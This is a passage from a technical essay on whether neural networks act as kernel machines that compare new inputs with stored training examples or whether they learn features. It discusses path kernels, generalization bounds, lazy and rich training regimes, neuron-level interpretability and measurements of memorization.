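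Courtois and colleagues conclude that a network learns only from similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. The second claim is right, but it is compatible with either view of what networks contain. To support Domingos, they present a network that filled in ordinary shapes almost perfectly and an intricate one badly. But they never computed the kernel for that network, because it required too much computation, and they had trained the network with a method their formula did not cover. They interpret the failure as a result of the network comparing the new shape with stored ones, but they did not test this.

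They did compute the kernel in smaller cases. In the simplest, a network had to classify 1,024 points as lying either on a circle of radius 1 or inside a disc of radius 0.5. It classified them all correctly, with a boundary at a radius of about 0.75. For several chosen points, they found the 100 training points with the most similar gradients, and these were largely the same as the nearest points by ordinary distance. It is therefore natural to describe this network as comparing a point with nearby training examples.

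The more revealing case was a row of 64 pixels with exactly two lit. The network had to decide whether the middle pixel, number 32, lay between them. Looking up the nearest row does not work here. For example, the answer is yes for a row with pixels 20 and 40 lit. The rows (20, 50) and (20, 25) each share one lit pixel with that row, so they are equally close, but the answer is yes for the first and no for the second. The network learned from 1,024 examples and then answered correctly on all 2,016 possible rows.

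The kernel explained part of this. Courtois and colleagues plotted the gradients for all the rows on a two-dimensional map, using a method that had no access to the answers. The rows formed three groups, with both lit pixels left of the middle, both right of it, or one on each side, which is the structure of a correct solution. The similarities themselves were much less helpful. The most similar pairs were rows that shared exactly one lit pixel, which also makes two rows close in the ordinary sense, so it was very hard to tell how the network separated the two answers. The researchers tried every row to confirm that the network had found the rule. With more than two lit pixels, plain gradient descent no longer gave accurate results outside the training set. Adam did, but they had no kernel formula for Adam, so they could examine the kernel only in a case small enough to check exhaustively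 without it.

They showed that a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly when given the network's gradients as input, but this test could hardly have failed. Most networks end in a linear layer, which multiplies the last activations by weights and adds them up. The gradient of the output with respect to those weights is the activations, so the full list of gradients always contains enough to reproduce the network's output by a weighted sum, as Courtois and colleagues prove. If the network is accurate, the linear classifier can be too. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on points in a circle and in an ellipse, and took the result as support for the idea that training organizes the gradients to suit the task. But the result follows from the network's accuracy, so it adds no evidence for that idea.

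Guo and colleagues are more cautious about generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Such generators sometimes collapse into producing only a few kinds of image. According to the formula, a preference for one kind of image spreads from some of the generator's inputs to others with similar gradients. They acknowledge that the formula does not explain where the preference comes from.

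### A bound that could have failed

An identity becomes useful when someone derives from it a number that could have turned out wrong, and some derivations don't produce one. Guo and colleagues prove that once training has settled, the remaining error lies almost entirely in directions that the final kernel cannot correct. They present this as an explanation of why networks generalize badly, but their proof uses the squared error averaged over all possible inputs, not only those in the training set. Training on that loss has settled when the gradient is almost zero, and the gradient is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by the network's gradient at that input. The theorem therefore restates the condition that training has stopped, and does not explain why a network does worse on new inputs than on its training examples.

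Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, do address that gap. They use a variant called the loss path kernel. Let z stand for an input together with its right answer, and let ℓ(w, z) be the loss on z when the weights are w. The kernel compares gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the output:

K(z, z′) = ∫ ∇ℓ(w(t), z) · ∇ℓ(w(t), z′) dt

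The chain rule then gives, for n training examples,

ℓ(final, z) = ℓ(initial, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ)

Every example has the same weight, −1/n, for every query, and the kernel is symmetric, so this version avoids the problem with query-dependent weights. The starting term still varies with z. The formula also gives the loss on a query, not the output, so applying it requires knowing the right answer.

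For kernel machines, a classical theorem limits how far the loss on new data can exceed the loss on the training data. The limit depends on the size of the machine in feature space and on each example's similarity to itself. Both take a simple form here. Averaging the formula above over the training examples shows that the squared size equals the total drop in training loss. An example's similarity to itself is the squared length of its loss gradient, added up over training. The main term of the new bound is therefore

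Γ = (2/n) × √(drop in training loss) × √(Σᵢ ∫ |∇ℓ(w(t), zᵢ)|² dt)

Anyone who has recorded the training run can compute Γ, without any test data.

The classical theorem assumes a kernel chosen independently of the data, but this kernel comes from training on the data. Chen and colleagues address this with a stability argument. They prove that replacing one training example changes the final weights by an amount proportional to 1/n, so training sets drawn from the same source produce nearly the same kernel. This partly answers the complaint that the kernel is known too late, although nobody can write it down before training.

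They compared Γ with the real gap in several experiments. In one, a small network learned to tell cats from dogs using 4,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. During training, Γ rose and then levelled off, as the gap did. An older bound, based on the size of the weights, came to 12,557 for the same network, far too large to be useful. Γ also followed the gap for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on all of CIFAR-10.

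In the experiment that bears most on rules and lookup tables, Chen and colleagues replaced a growing share of the cat and dog labels with random ones. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. As the share of random labels grew, the gap and Γ both increased, because examples that contradict the general pattern keep the gradients large for longer. The formula holds for both clean and random labels, but its terms differ in size, and measuring them gave some indication of how much the network had to memorize.

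The result is limited as a guarantee. It assumes gradient flow, a smooth network and a loss between 0 and 1. The full bound adds further terms to Γ, and for networks one of them can grow with training time until it is as large as the greatest possible gap. The version for random batches has an extra term proportional to training time divided by √n, which also grows that large in a long run. The experiments do support the claim that Γ moves with the gap, and Chen and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to stop training or to compare network designs.

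The bound also may not give much support to the exemplar view. In its final form, Γ contains only the drop in loss and the size of each example's own gradients, with no comparison between examples. Chen and colleagues use it to argue for the benefits of feature learning, using a task in which the answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional input. For a network that learns this direction, Γ shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, while their corresponding bound for a fixed kernel does not.

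### Fixing the kernel before training

An equivalence with a kernel machine is informative if we can fix the kernel, or at least predict it, before training the network. We can then use it to predict the network's answers and check whether those predictions are right. If we can only compute the kernel from the trained network, the equivalence just redescribes answers we could already get by running the network.

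A linear model passes this test. Its tangent kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, whatever the weights are. For the model with training inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and targets 1 and 0, the similarities are 1 between the first input and itself, 1 between the two inputs, and 2 between the second input and itself. The example weights must reproduce the targets, which gives two equations:

a₁ + a₂ = 1
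a₁ + 2a₂ = 0

The solution is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1, the same weights that gradient descent reached step by step. The model's answers can therefore be calculated without training it. Very wide networks can come close to this under certain settings, because their tangent kernel barely changes during training.

A kernel that changes during training can also pass if we can calculate the change beforehand. In the toy network y = u × v × x, the two weights start equal and gradient flow keeps them equal. The tangent kernel, (u² + v²) × x × x′, is therefore always twice the network's current output on the input 1, multiplied by x × x′. That output must rise from 0.25 to the target of 1, so we can calculate from the starting weights and the target that the kernel will grow fourfold.

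*Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression*, a 2025 blog post, passes over this distinction. Kernel ridge regression is a kernel machine that finds its weights by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the solution. The post defends Domingos's theorem because it lets theorists apply their analysis of such methods to deep learning. It describes networks whose representations hardly change as having a fixed kernel, and all others as having an evolving one. But Courtois and colleagues observe that in most applications of kernel machines, someone chooses the kernel by hand before fitting the weights. An analysis that starts from a given kernel does not apply to an evolving one until someone can say how it will evolve.

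Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that predicting the kernel would require a theory of how training changes a network's features. They trained one two-layer network to reproduce a sine curve and another to reproduce a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values. Nearby inputs had similar gradients after training on the sine curve, but after training on the square wave, two almost identical inputs could have very different gradients if they lay on either side of a jump. The kernel had taken on the shape of the function the network was learning, so the network's design and the distance between inputs were not enough to determine it.

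## The case that networks learn features of their own

The strongest support for the exemplar view comes from very wide networks, because under one way of scaling the weights, their tangent kernel can be calculated before training begins. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that such a network behaves as a fixed kernel machine. Its neurons, the individual entries in each layer's list of activations, hardly change during training. Defenders of the feature-learning view accept the proof but argue that the networks people use in practice don't behave this way.

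### Wide networks and the lazy regime

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Neuron j multiplies the input by its own weights wⱼ, applies a simple function φ, and feeds the result to the output with weight vⱼ:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ · x)

All the weights start as random numbers of size about 1. The n terms in the sum have random signs, so their total has size about √n, and the factor 1/√n brings the output back to about 1.

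Suppose n is 10,000 and training has to raise the output on some example by 1. The factor in front is 1/100, so shifting each vⱼ by 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the output by about 0.0001 per neuron, and 10,000 such contributions add up to 1. With a million neurons, a shift of 0.001 is enough. The same arithmetic applies to the weights inside each neuron. The wider the network, the less each neuron has to change, and at infinite width no individual neuron changes.

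The tangent kernel of this network is an average over its neurons:

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [φ(wⱼ · x) φ(wⱼ · x′) + vⱼ² φ′(wⱼ · x) φ′(wⱼ · x′) (x · x′)]

Here φ′ is the slope of φ. An average over very many random neurons is nearly the same for every random start, and it stays constant if the neurons do. Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for fully connected networks of any depth, assuming a smooth φ and a fixed length of training. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, φ and the spread of the starting weights.

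This is the lazy regime, in which the tangent kernel barely changes. If the loss is the squared error and training runs to the end, the output on a query is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the untrained network and the weights aᵢ are whatever makes the formula reproduce every training target. These weights are the same for every query, and anyone can find them without training the network, so this formula avoids the main objections to Domingos's. In this limit the exemplar view is right. Jacot and colleagues also checked the theory on MNIST and on points around a circle, where wide networks came close to the theoretical behaviour.

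The drawback of the lazy limit is that the network's internal representations stay as they were at random initialization. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) contrast this with the rich regime, where the representations adapt and the kernel evolves towards the function the network is learning. They say practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit.

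### A scaling under which neurons change

Width alone does not make a network lazy. Suppose the factor 1/√n is replaced with 1/n and the learning rate is multiplied by n. The output's gradient with respect to each weight is now about 1/n, but each step is n times longer, so every weight moves by about 1. Each neuron then changes the output by about 1/n, and n neurons together change it by about 1. This is the same change in output as before, but now every neuron changes substantially, however many there are.

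Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of such choices. Each choice specifies how the learning rate and, for each layer, the multiplying factor and the spread of the starting weights depend on width. Some choices make the numbers in the network grow without bound, and others leave its output unchanged for any fixed number of steps. For all the rest, they proved that at infinite width either the activations of the last hidden layer change during training or the network follows a fixed kernel, but never both.

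The default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library, lead to a fixed kernel because the learning rate has to be inversely proportional to the network's width, or training blows up. Yang and Hu instead proposed the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up. For a network with one hidden layer, this amounts to the 1/n scaling above.

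They computed the feature-learning limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method that gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. With a fixed kernel, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random even after training. In the feature-learning limit, the cities and states separated into two groups. That limit also completed analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen" better than the fixed kernel did, and networks of ordinary width approached its score as they grew wider. The ranking was the same on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters that a model must recognize from a few examples.

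Yang and Hu call the absence of feature learning "a fatal weakness" of tangent-kernel theory as a model of practical networks. Their theorem covers only a limit in which the number of training steps stays fixed while the width grows, and they stress that a network of ordinary width can learn features even under the default settings. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether any particular network learned features, but it does refute the argument that large networks must be fixed kernel machines because they are wide.

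### A kernel that changes to fit its task

A network with three weights is enough to show the difference between the two regimes. It has a single hidden neuron, takes two-entry inputs, and computes

f(x) = u (v · x)

where u is one number and v is a list of two. The gradient of the output is v · x with respect to u, and u times x with respect to v. The tangent kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (v · x)(v · x′) + u² (x · x′)

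The training examples are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 0, so only the first entry of the input matters. Training has to bring u times v to (1, 0), and many combinations of u and v give that product.

A conservation law determines which combination gradient flow reaches. Write e₁ and e₂ for the errors on the two examples, output minus target, and use half the squared error as the loss. Then

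du/dt = −(e₁v₁ + e₂v₂), dv₁/dt = −e₁u, dv₂/dt = −e₂u

Multiplying the first rate by 2u gives the rate at which u² changes, −2u(e₁v₁ + e₂v₂). Multiplying the other two rates by 2v₁ and 2v₂ and adding the results gives the same rate for |v|² = v₁² + v₂², so u² − |v|² never changes.

Start with u = 0.1 and v = (0.1, 0.1). The conserved quantity is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. At the end v₂ is zero, u × v₁ is 1, and u² − v₁² is still −0.01, which gives u² ≈ 0.995 and v₁² ≈ 1.005. Now start the same network with u = 10 and v = (0, 0). The conserved quantity is 100, and training ends with u² ≈ 100.01 and v₁² ≈ 0.01. The kernel values are:

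| Start | Input | Kernel with itself before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.1, v = (0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.02 | about 2.0 |
| u = 0.1, v = (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 1) | 0.02 | about 1.0 |
| u = 10, v = (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 100 | about 100.02 |
| u = 10, v = (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | about 100.01 |

With small starting weights, the network is in the rich regime, and its kernel grows a hundredfold along the entry that matters and fiftyfold along the one that doesn't. With a large u, the network is in the lazy regime, and its kernel changes by about 0.02%, even though the network has only one hidden neuron. The path kernel formula holds exactly in both cases.

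Both trained networks compute the same function, because two examples are enough to fix both entries of u times v, but they respond differently to further training. Suppose someone then trains both on (1, 1) with target 2, where both currently output 1. In the rich network, the new example's similarity is about 2 to (1, 0) and about 1 to (0, 1), so the output on (1, 0) at first rises twice as fast as the output on (0, 1). These two similarities were equal before any training, so the rich network has kept information from its first task that the first entry matters. The lazy network raises both outputs almost equally, because it has kept little from that task besides its current outputs.

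### What a fixed kernel costs

On some tasks, a fixed kernel provably needs far more data than the problem requires. Suppose each input is a list of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and the learner isn't told which pair the target uses. Over all inputs, the products of different pairs are uncorrelated.

A kernel machine with n training examples can output only a constant plus a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xᵢ). If the kernel is fixed in advance, these functions are the same whichever pair of entries determines the target. The 4,950 possible targets, one for each pair, are uncorrelated, so the fractions of their variation that n functions can explain add up to at most n. Averaged over the pairs, the machine therefore explains at most n/4,950 of the target's variation, and it needs at least 2,475 examples to explain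 half. With d entries instead of 100, it needs at least d(d − 1)/4 examples, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples this minimum.

A learner that tried every pair would need about 20 examples. A wrong pair has an even chance of agreeing with each label, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing with 20 in a row. Gradient descent on a network doesn't try every pair. The argument proves that no fixed kernel can do well on all of these tasks with few examples, but it sets no upper limit on how many examples a network needs.

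Yang and Hu cite a proof that covers actual training for networks with one hidden layer. Under the 1/n scaling, the network can find the few directions in the input that matter, and its error bounds don't grow with the number of irrelevant entries. The fixed-kernel limit lacks this ability. Chen and colleagues' comparison of bounds supported the same conclusion, but fixed kernels may do better than their weak upper bound suggests. The counting argument above rules out that possibility because it gives a lower bound.

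Researchers can measure the gap on real data by comparing a normally trained network with a kernel machine that uses the same network's tangent kernel from before training. In one such comparison, the kernel machine's accuracy was about 0.5% lower than the network's on MNIST, 13% lower on CIFAR photographs and 18% lower on part of ImageNet, a larger and more varied photograph collection. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it. Even on MNIST, where the accuracies were close, the network's weights followed a different path from the one they would follow if the kernel stayed fixed.

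*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which fixed kernels often did better than networks of ordinary width, although convolutional networks usually beat the kernels. Good accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network learned features, and on an easy task the starting kernel may already be good enough. The case for feature learning is strongest on harder tasks, where networks do much better than their starting kernels.

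### Whether a lazy network can have features

Some researchers conclude from the mathematics of the infinite-width limit that a lazy network can't learn features at all. Any neuron that detects cars after training would have had to detect them before training, when the weights were random. Others object that a feature can be a direction in a layer's activations rather than a single neuron, and that this direction can combine thousands of neurons whose individual activations change very little. Jacot and colleagues made a similar point in their original paper, where they said that individual activations barely vary during training but that their collective variation is significant and allows the lower layers to learn.

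The arithmetic partly supports both sides. A lazy network does change its hidden layers, but mainly along directions that its output already uses. In a layer of n neurons, each activation shifts by about 1/√n. If the activations are added up with random signs, the shifts mostly cancel and total about 1, while the sum itself is of size √n. Almost every direction therefore changes very little relative to its size. The exceptions are combinations that weight each neuron by its effect on the output. In those, the small shifts add up, and the change is about as large as the change in the output.

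Another objection is that useful features may already be present in the random initial network. Large random networks can contain smaller networks that perform well without any training, so perhaps a car detector, or something close to one, exists before training begins. Training would then consist of picking out features that chance had supplied, which is much how Domingos describes all networks. It is hard to see how chance could supply detectors for everything a large model recognizes, but the infinite-width theorems don't rule it out.

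Transfer between tasks is a clearer test. Suppose a lazy network learns to answer +1 for pictures with eyes and −1 for the rest, and then has to learn the opposite answers from a few examples. The first task has not changed its kernel, only its starting output, which is now wrong by 2 on every picture. An untrained network that outputs 0 would be wrong by only 1. The earlier training has therefore made the second task harder, even though both tasks depend on eyes. A network in the rich regime that has built an eye detector can learn the new answers by reversing the sign of one output weight. A lazy network can benefit from earlier training only if the old answers are a good first guess at the new ones.

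St-Arnaud and colleagues try to recover features within the lazy regime by defining them differently, as the similarity between two inputs across the whole last hidden layer, measured by the dot product of their activations. They prove that, with probability 1, this dot product changes during training, even at infinite width. They also argue that Yang and Hu's Word2Vec result depends on a special case. With a single hidden layer and a separate input entry for each word, the untrained network gives any two words unrelated activations, and lazy training keeps them unrelated. With two hidden layers and ReLU units, different words have correlated activations from the start.

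That is a fair criticism of the Word2Vec experiment as evidence about deep networks, but the new definition is easy to meet. A quantity can meet it by changing during training, even if the change is too small to affect how the layer groups its inputs. Under Jacot and colleagues' scaling, the dot product of two inputs' activations grows in proportion to the width n, while the amount that training changes it does not grow. At a width of a million, training changes the dot product by roughly a millionth of its total.

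The results of the experiment that St-Arnaud and colleagues offer in support don't match what the lazy limit predicts. They trained a network with two hidden layers on a sample of text, at widths of 10,000 and 30,000, and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. The distance rose from 4.9 to 10.6, when in the limit it should be about the same at both widths. Dividing by the square root of the width gives the typical shift per neuron, which rose from about 0.049 to 0.061 when it should have fallen to about 0.028. The largest single-neuron shift also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, although they describe such shifts as vanishing with width. The hidden layers did change, but these networks are poor evidence about what happens when a network is truly lazy.

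### Neurons with one main job

The most direct evidence for learned features comes from looking inside trained networks. An early success was Nanda and colleagues' *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which explained how a small network performs modular addition: add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. The network first memorized its training examples, and only much later became accurate on pairs it had not seen, a delayed jump known as grokking. By then it represented each number as a set of waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w. It combined these using the standard identity

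cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. Nobody designed these waves into the network, and its random starting weights did not contain them. But the network was tiny and its task artificial, and for years researchers had much less success in reading the neurons of language models.

The usual explanation for that difficulty was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by having unrelated ones share neurons. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, which is different from the superposition of training examples in the exemplar view. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main evidence. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate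 poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Examples include neurons for Donald Trump and the Titanic. In 2023, an automated method at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons responding to more things as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". It seems to mix unrelated things if examined only after training. Cammarata also retrained versions of an image-recognition network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts. For example, where a smaller version had a single car neuron, larger versions had separate neurons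 for particular kinds of car.

The 90% figure depends on where the line falls between one job and two, and on how much weak activations count. Cammarata presents it as a rough indication. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

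Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. This matters for the feature-learning view, on which features explain behaviour, because a neuron could have a clear label without contributing to any answer.

Other work supports the claim that neurons are reasonable units to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Sparse autoencoders are separate models trained to untangle a network's activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they fire.

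Sceptics doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear function, explaining one answer from a large model may require accounting for a very large number of them.

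This dispute is about how completely anyone can explain a network, but showing that a network learned features doesn't require a complete explanation. In the lazy regime, each neuron would keep essentially the same function it had at random initialization. A Titanic neuron is very unlikely to arise that way, and a large share of neurons with such specific functions is strong evidence that pretraining was rich. This evidence doesn't count against the path formula, which allows the tangent kernel to change.

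### Kernel machines that learn their kernel

An intermediate position keeps the sum over examples and treats the similarity measure as something the network learns. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, develop this for networks whose tangent kernel changes a great deal. Under gradient flow with squared error, they prove that one matrix A, computed from the kernels along the path, connects what happens on the training examples to what happens on test inputs:

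change in test outputs = A × change in training outputs

If the kernel never changes, A is the matrix used in ordinary kernel regression. In the experiment, the difference between the current and starting kernels peaked at 4.8 times the size of the starting kernel and settled at 2.4 times. The changes in test outputs predicted using A had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. The identity is exact, so the remaining error presumably comes from computing it numerically.

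Like the path kernel, A is unknown until training is over. But Litman and Guo also derive a training rule that could have failed when tested. It updates a weight only if the weight's gradients are consistent enough across the examples in a batch. The square of their average must exceed their variance divided by one less than the batch size. Suppose five examples give a weight the gradients 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The squared average is 1 and the variance is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.1 and the rule updates the weight. If the gradients are 5, 2, 0, −1 and −1, the squared average is still 1, but the variance is 5.2 and the threshold is 1.3. The rule doesn't update the weight, because the apparent trend comes mostly from one example. Adding the rule to Adam made grokking happen five times faster.

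The recursive feature machine goes further, because it includes an explicit recipe for changing the kernel. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mechanism for Feature Learning in Neural Networks and Backpropagation-Free Machine Learning Models*. It is a kernel machine with no layers or neurons, and its similarity can be e^(−d), as in the loan example, except that the distance d depends on a table of numbers M:

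d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

Training alternates between two operations:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel machine to the examples with the current M. At the start, M makes d the usual straight-line distance.
2. Measure how steeply the fitted prediction changes with each entry of the input, at every training example. The new M contains the averages of the products of these slopes, for every pair of entries. Then repeat.

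Suppose the bank's records include each borrower's salary and house number. The first fit gives both equal weight. But if repayment depends only on salary, the prediction changes steeply with salary and hardly at all with house number. The new M shrinks differences in house number, so the next fit counts borrowers with similar salaries as close, whatever their house numbers. In the extreme case where the slope is 1 for salary and 0 for house number everywhere, the distance between the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) falls from 5 to 0.

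Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that the layers of a neural network learn in a similar way. They hypothesize that multiplying a layer's table of weights by its transpose gives approximately a multiple of M, computed from the network's slopes with respect to that layer's inputs. The three-weight network above satisfies this exactly, because its slopes are u times v and its first-layer weights are v. The match is guaranteed in a network that small, so only measurements on larger networks can test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds in those networks, it describes how training changes the kernel, which the path formula leaves open. It doesn't fully meet the demand for a kernel known in advance, because each new M depends on the previous fit.

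A recursive feature machine stores its examples and its learned similarity separately. The bank could delete every loan record and keep M, which would still encode that salary matters and house numbers don't. Or it could keep the records and reset M to its starting value. A neural network holds both in the same weights, so you can't tell from its design how much of what it learned is about particular examples and how much is about features they share.

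## How much networks memorize

Researchers have tried to measure how much of what a network learns is about particular examples. Their simplest method is to train the network on data with nothing else to learn.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset a random label, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a truck. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them, and one with about 1.6 million weights fitted 100% of them. It labelled 9.78% of new pictures correctly, about the same as guessing among ten categories. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network again fitted 100% of the training labels, but it labelled 85.75% of new pictures correctly. A larger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

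This experiment ruled out many researchers' assumption that large networks do well on new data because something in their design or training stops them from fitting arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle of why a learning method that can fit almost anything still generalizes well.

We can conclude much less about the exemplar view from this experiment. A network that memorizes every label when there is no pattern to learn may work differently when there is one. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the network still fitted every label, but its accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. It had evidently learned the remaining pattern while memorizing the exceptions. Even a network trained on purely random labels does more than store them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained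 With Random Labels?* (2020) found that pretraining on random labels can help a network learn from fresh pictures afterwards, although under some conditions it hurts because the later layers have become too specialized.

### Rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner often has to memorize some labels to be as accurate as possible. Feldman's definition compares training with and without the example in question:

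mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training on all the data) − P(correct on example i after training without it)

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

The argument depends on the long tail, the many rare kinds of thing in most real data. Suppose a learner has 10,000 photographs of birds. Each kind of bird in one half of all kinds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in any given photograph, and each kind in the other half has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A kind from the more common half has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the collection, and a kind from the rarer half has about a 9% chance. The odds are therefore about four to one that a kind that appears only once belongs to the more common half and is worth knowing. The learner can't tell which half it belongs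 to, so it has to memorize the useless kinds too to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman also calculated the added error for a more realistic distribution, with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples, and the i-th most common kind appearing in proportion to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's, which is about 15%. Training methods that strictly limit the effect of any single example lose accuracy in practice. Feldman cites one that reached 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training of the same model.

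In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by estimating how much networks memorized individual training examples. Some of the memorized examples were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help networks generalize to new combinations of features. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

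One training picture can be the reason a network labels a similar new picture correctly, even if the network doesn't compare the two. Feldman's score doesn't separate networks that predict by comparison from those that don't. A nearest-neighbour vote is a pure exemplar method, since it only stores examples and looks them up. But if we delete a typical picture of a dog, its neighbours still vote "dog", so the picture's memorization score is zero. Conversely, a network that has learned features for beaks and plumage can memorize the name of a rare bird by attaching it to an unusual combination of those features.

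Feldman's theory requires only that an answer learned for one member of a kind carries over to the others. It doesn't specify whether the similarity that makes this possible was fixed in advance or learned. Feldman remarks that the kinds depend on the representation the learner uses.

### Counting the bits

We can also measure how much information about its training data a network holds in total. A model's ability to produce a text is weak evidence that it memorized the text. For example, a language model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100 may have seen the answer in training or may have calculated it.

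Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate these possibilities by means of data compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a compression program using that model can record the text in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question. What the trained model saves beyond the reference model is unintended memorization:

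unintended memorization of x = −log₂ p(reference) + log₂ max(p(reference), p(trained))

Suppose the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰. Encoding the text takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained one, so the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the trained model gives the text a lower probability than the reference model, memorization is counted as zero. Morris and colleagues count the rest of the trained model's information about the text as generalization.

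To measure how much a model can memorize, researchers trained language models on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits (11 per token), none of which a model could infer from the other sequences. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters (roughly, weights). As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorized rose and then stopped at a level roughly proportional to the model's size. They estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so networks use little of the extra precision for storage.

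At that rate, a model with one billion parameters can hold about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training data of Meta's Llama 3 models at 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, which is more than 15,000 times as much. Text cannot be compressed nearly that much, so the model could not store all of this data. The calculation extrapolates from much smaller models, but the capacity estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands to change that conclusion.

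A network trained on that much text can't keep a separate record of each document. This doesn't refute Domingos, since a superposed memory doesn't need separate records. But such a memory can retain very little about most individual documents and will mainly reflect what many documents share.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. With this data, a model can save space by learning patterns that many texts share. Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, the model memorized less about each text as the researchers added more texts. Performance on new text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity and improved quickly beyond it. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store texts separately has to share information between them, and that this leads to generalization.

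Another test gave models the first 32 tokens of a training text and checked whether they completed it correctly. Models with very small training sets completed every text. With large training sets, the success rate on training texts fell to almost exactly the rate on texts outside the training set, so a correct completion was evidence of good prediction rather than a stored copy.

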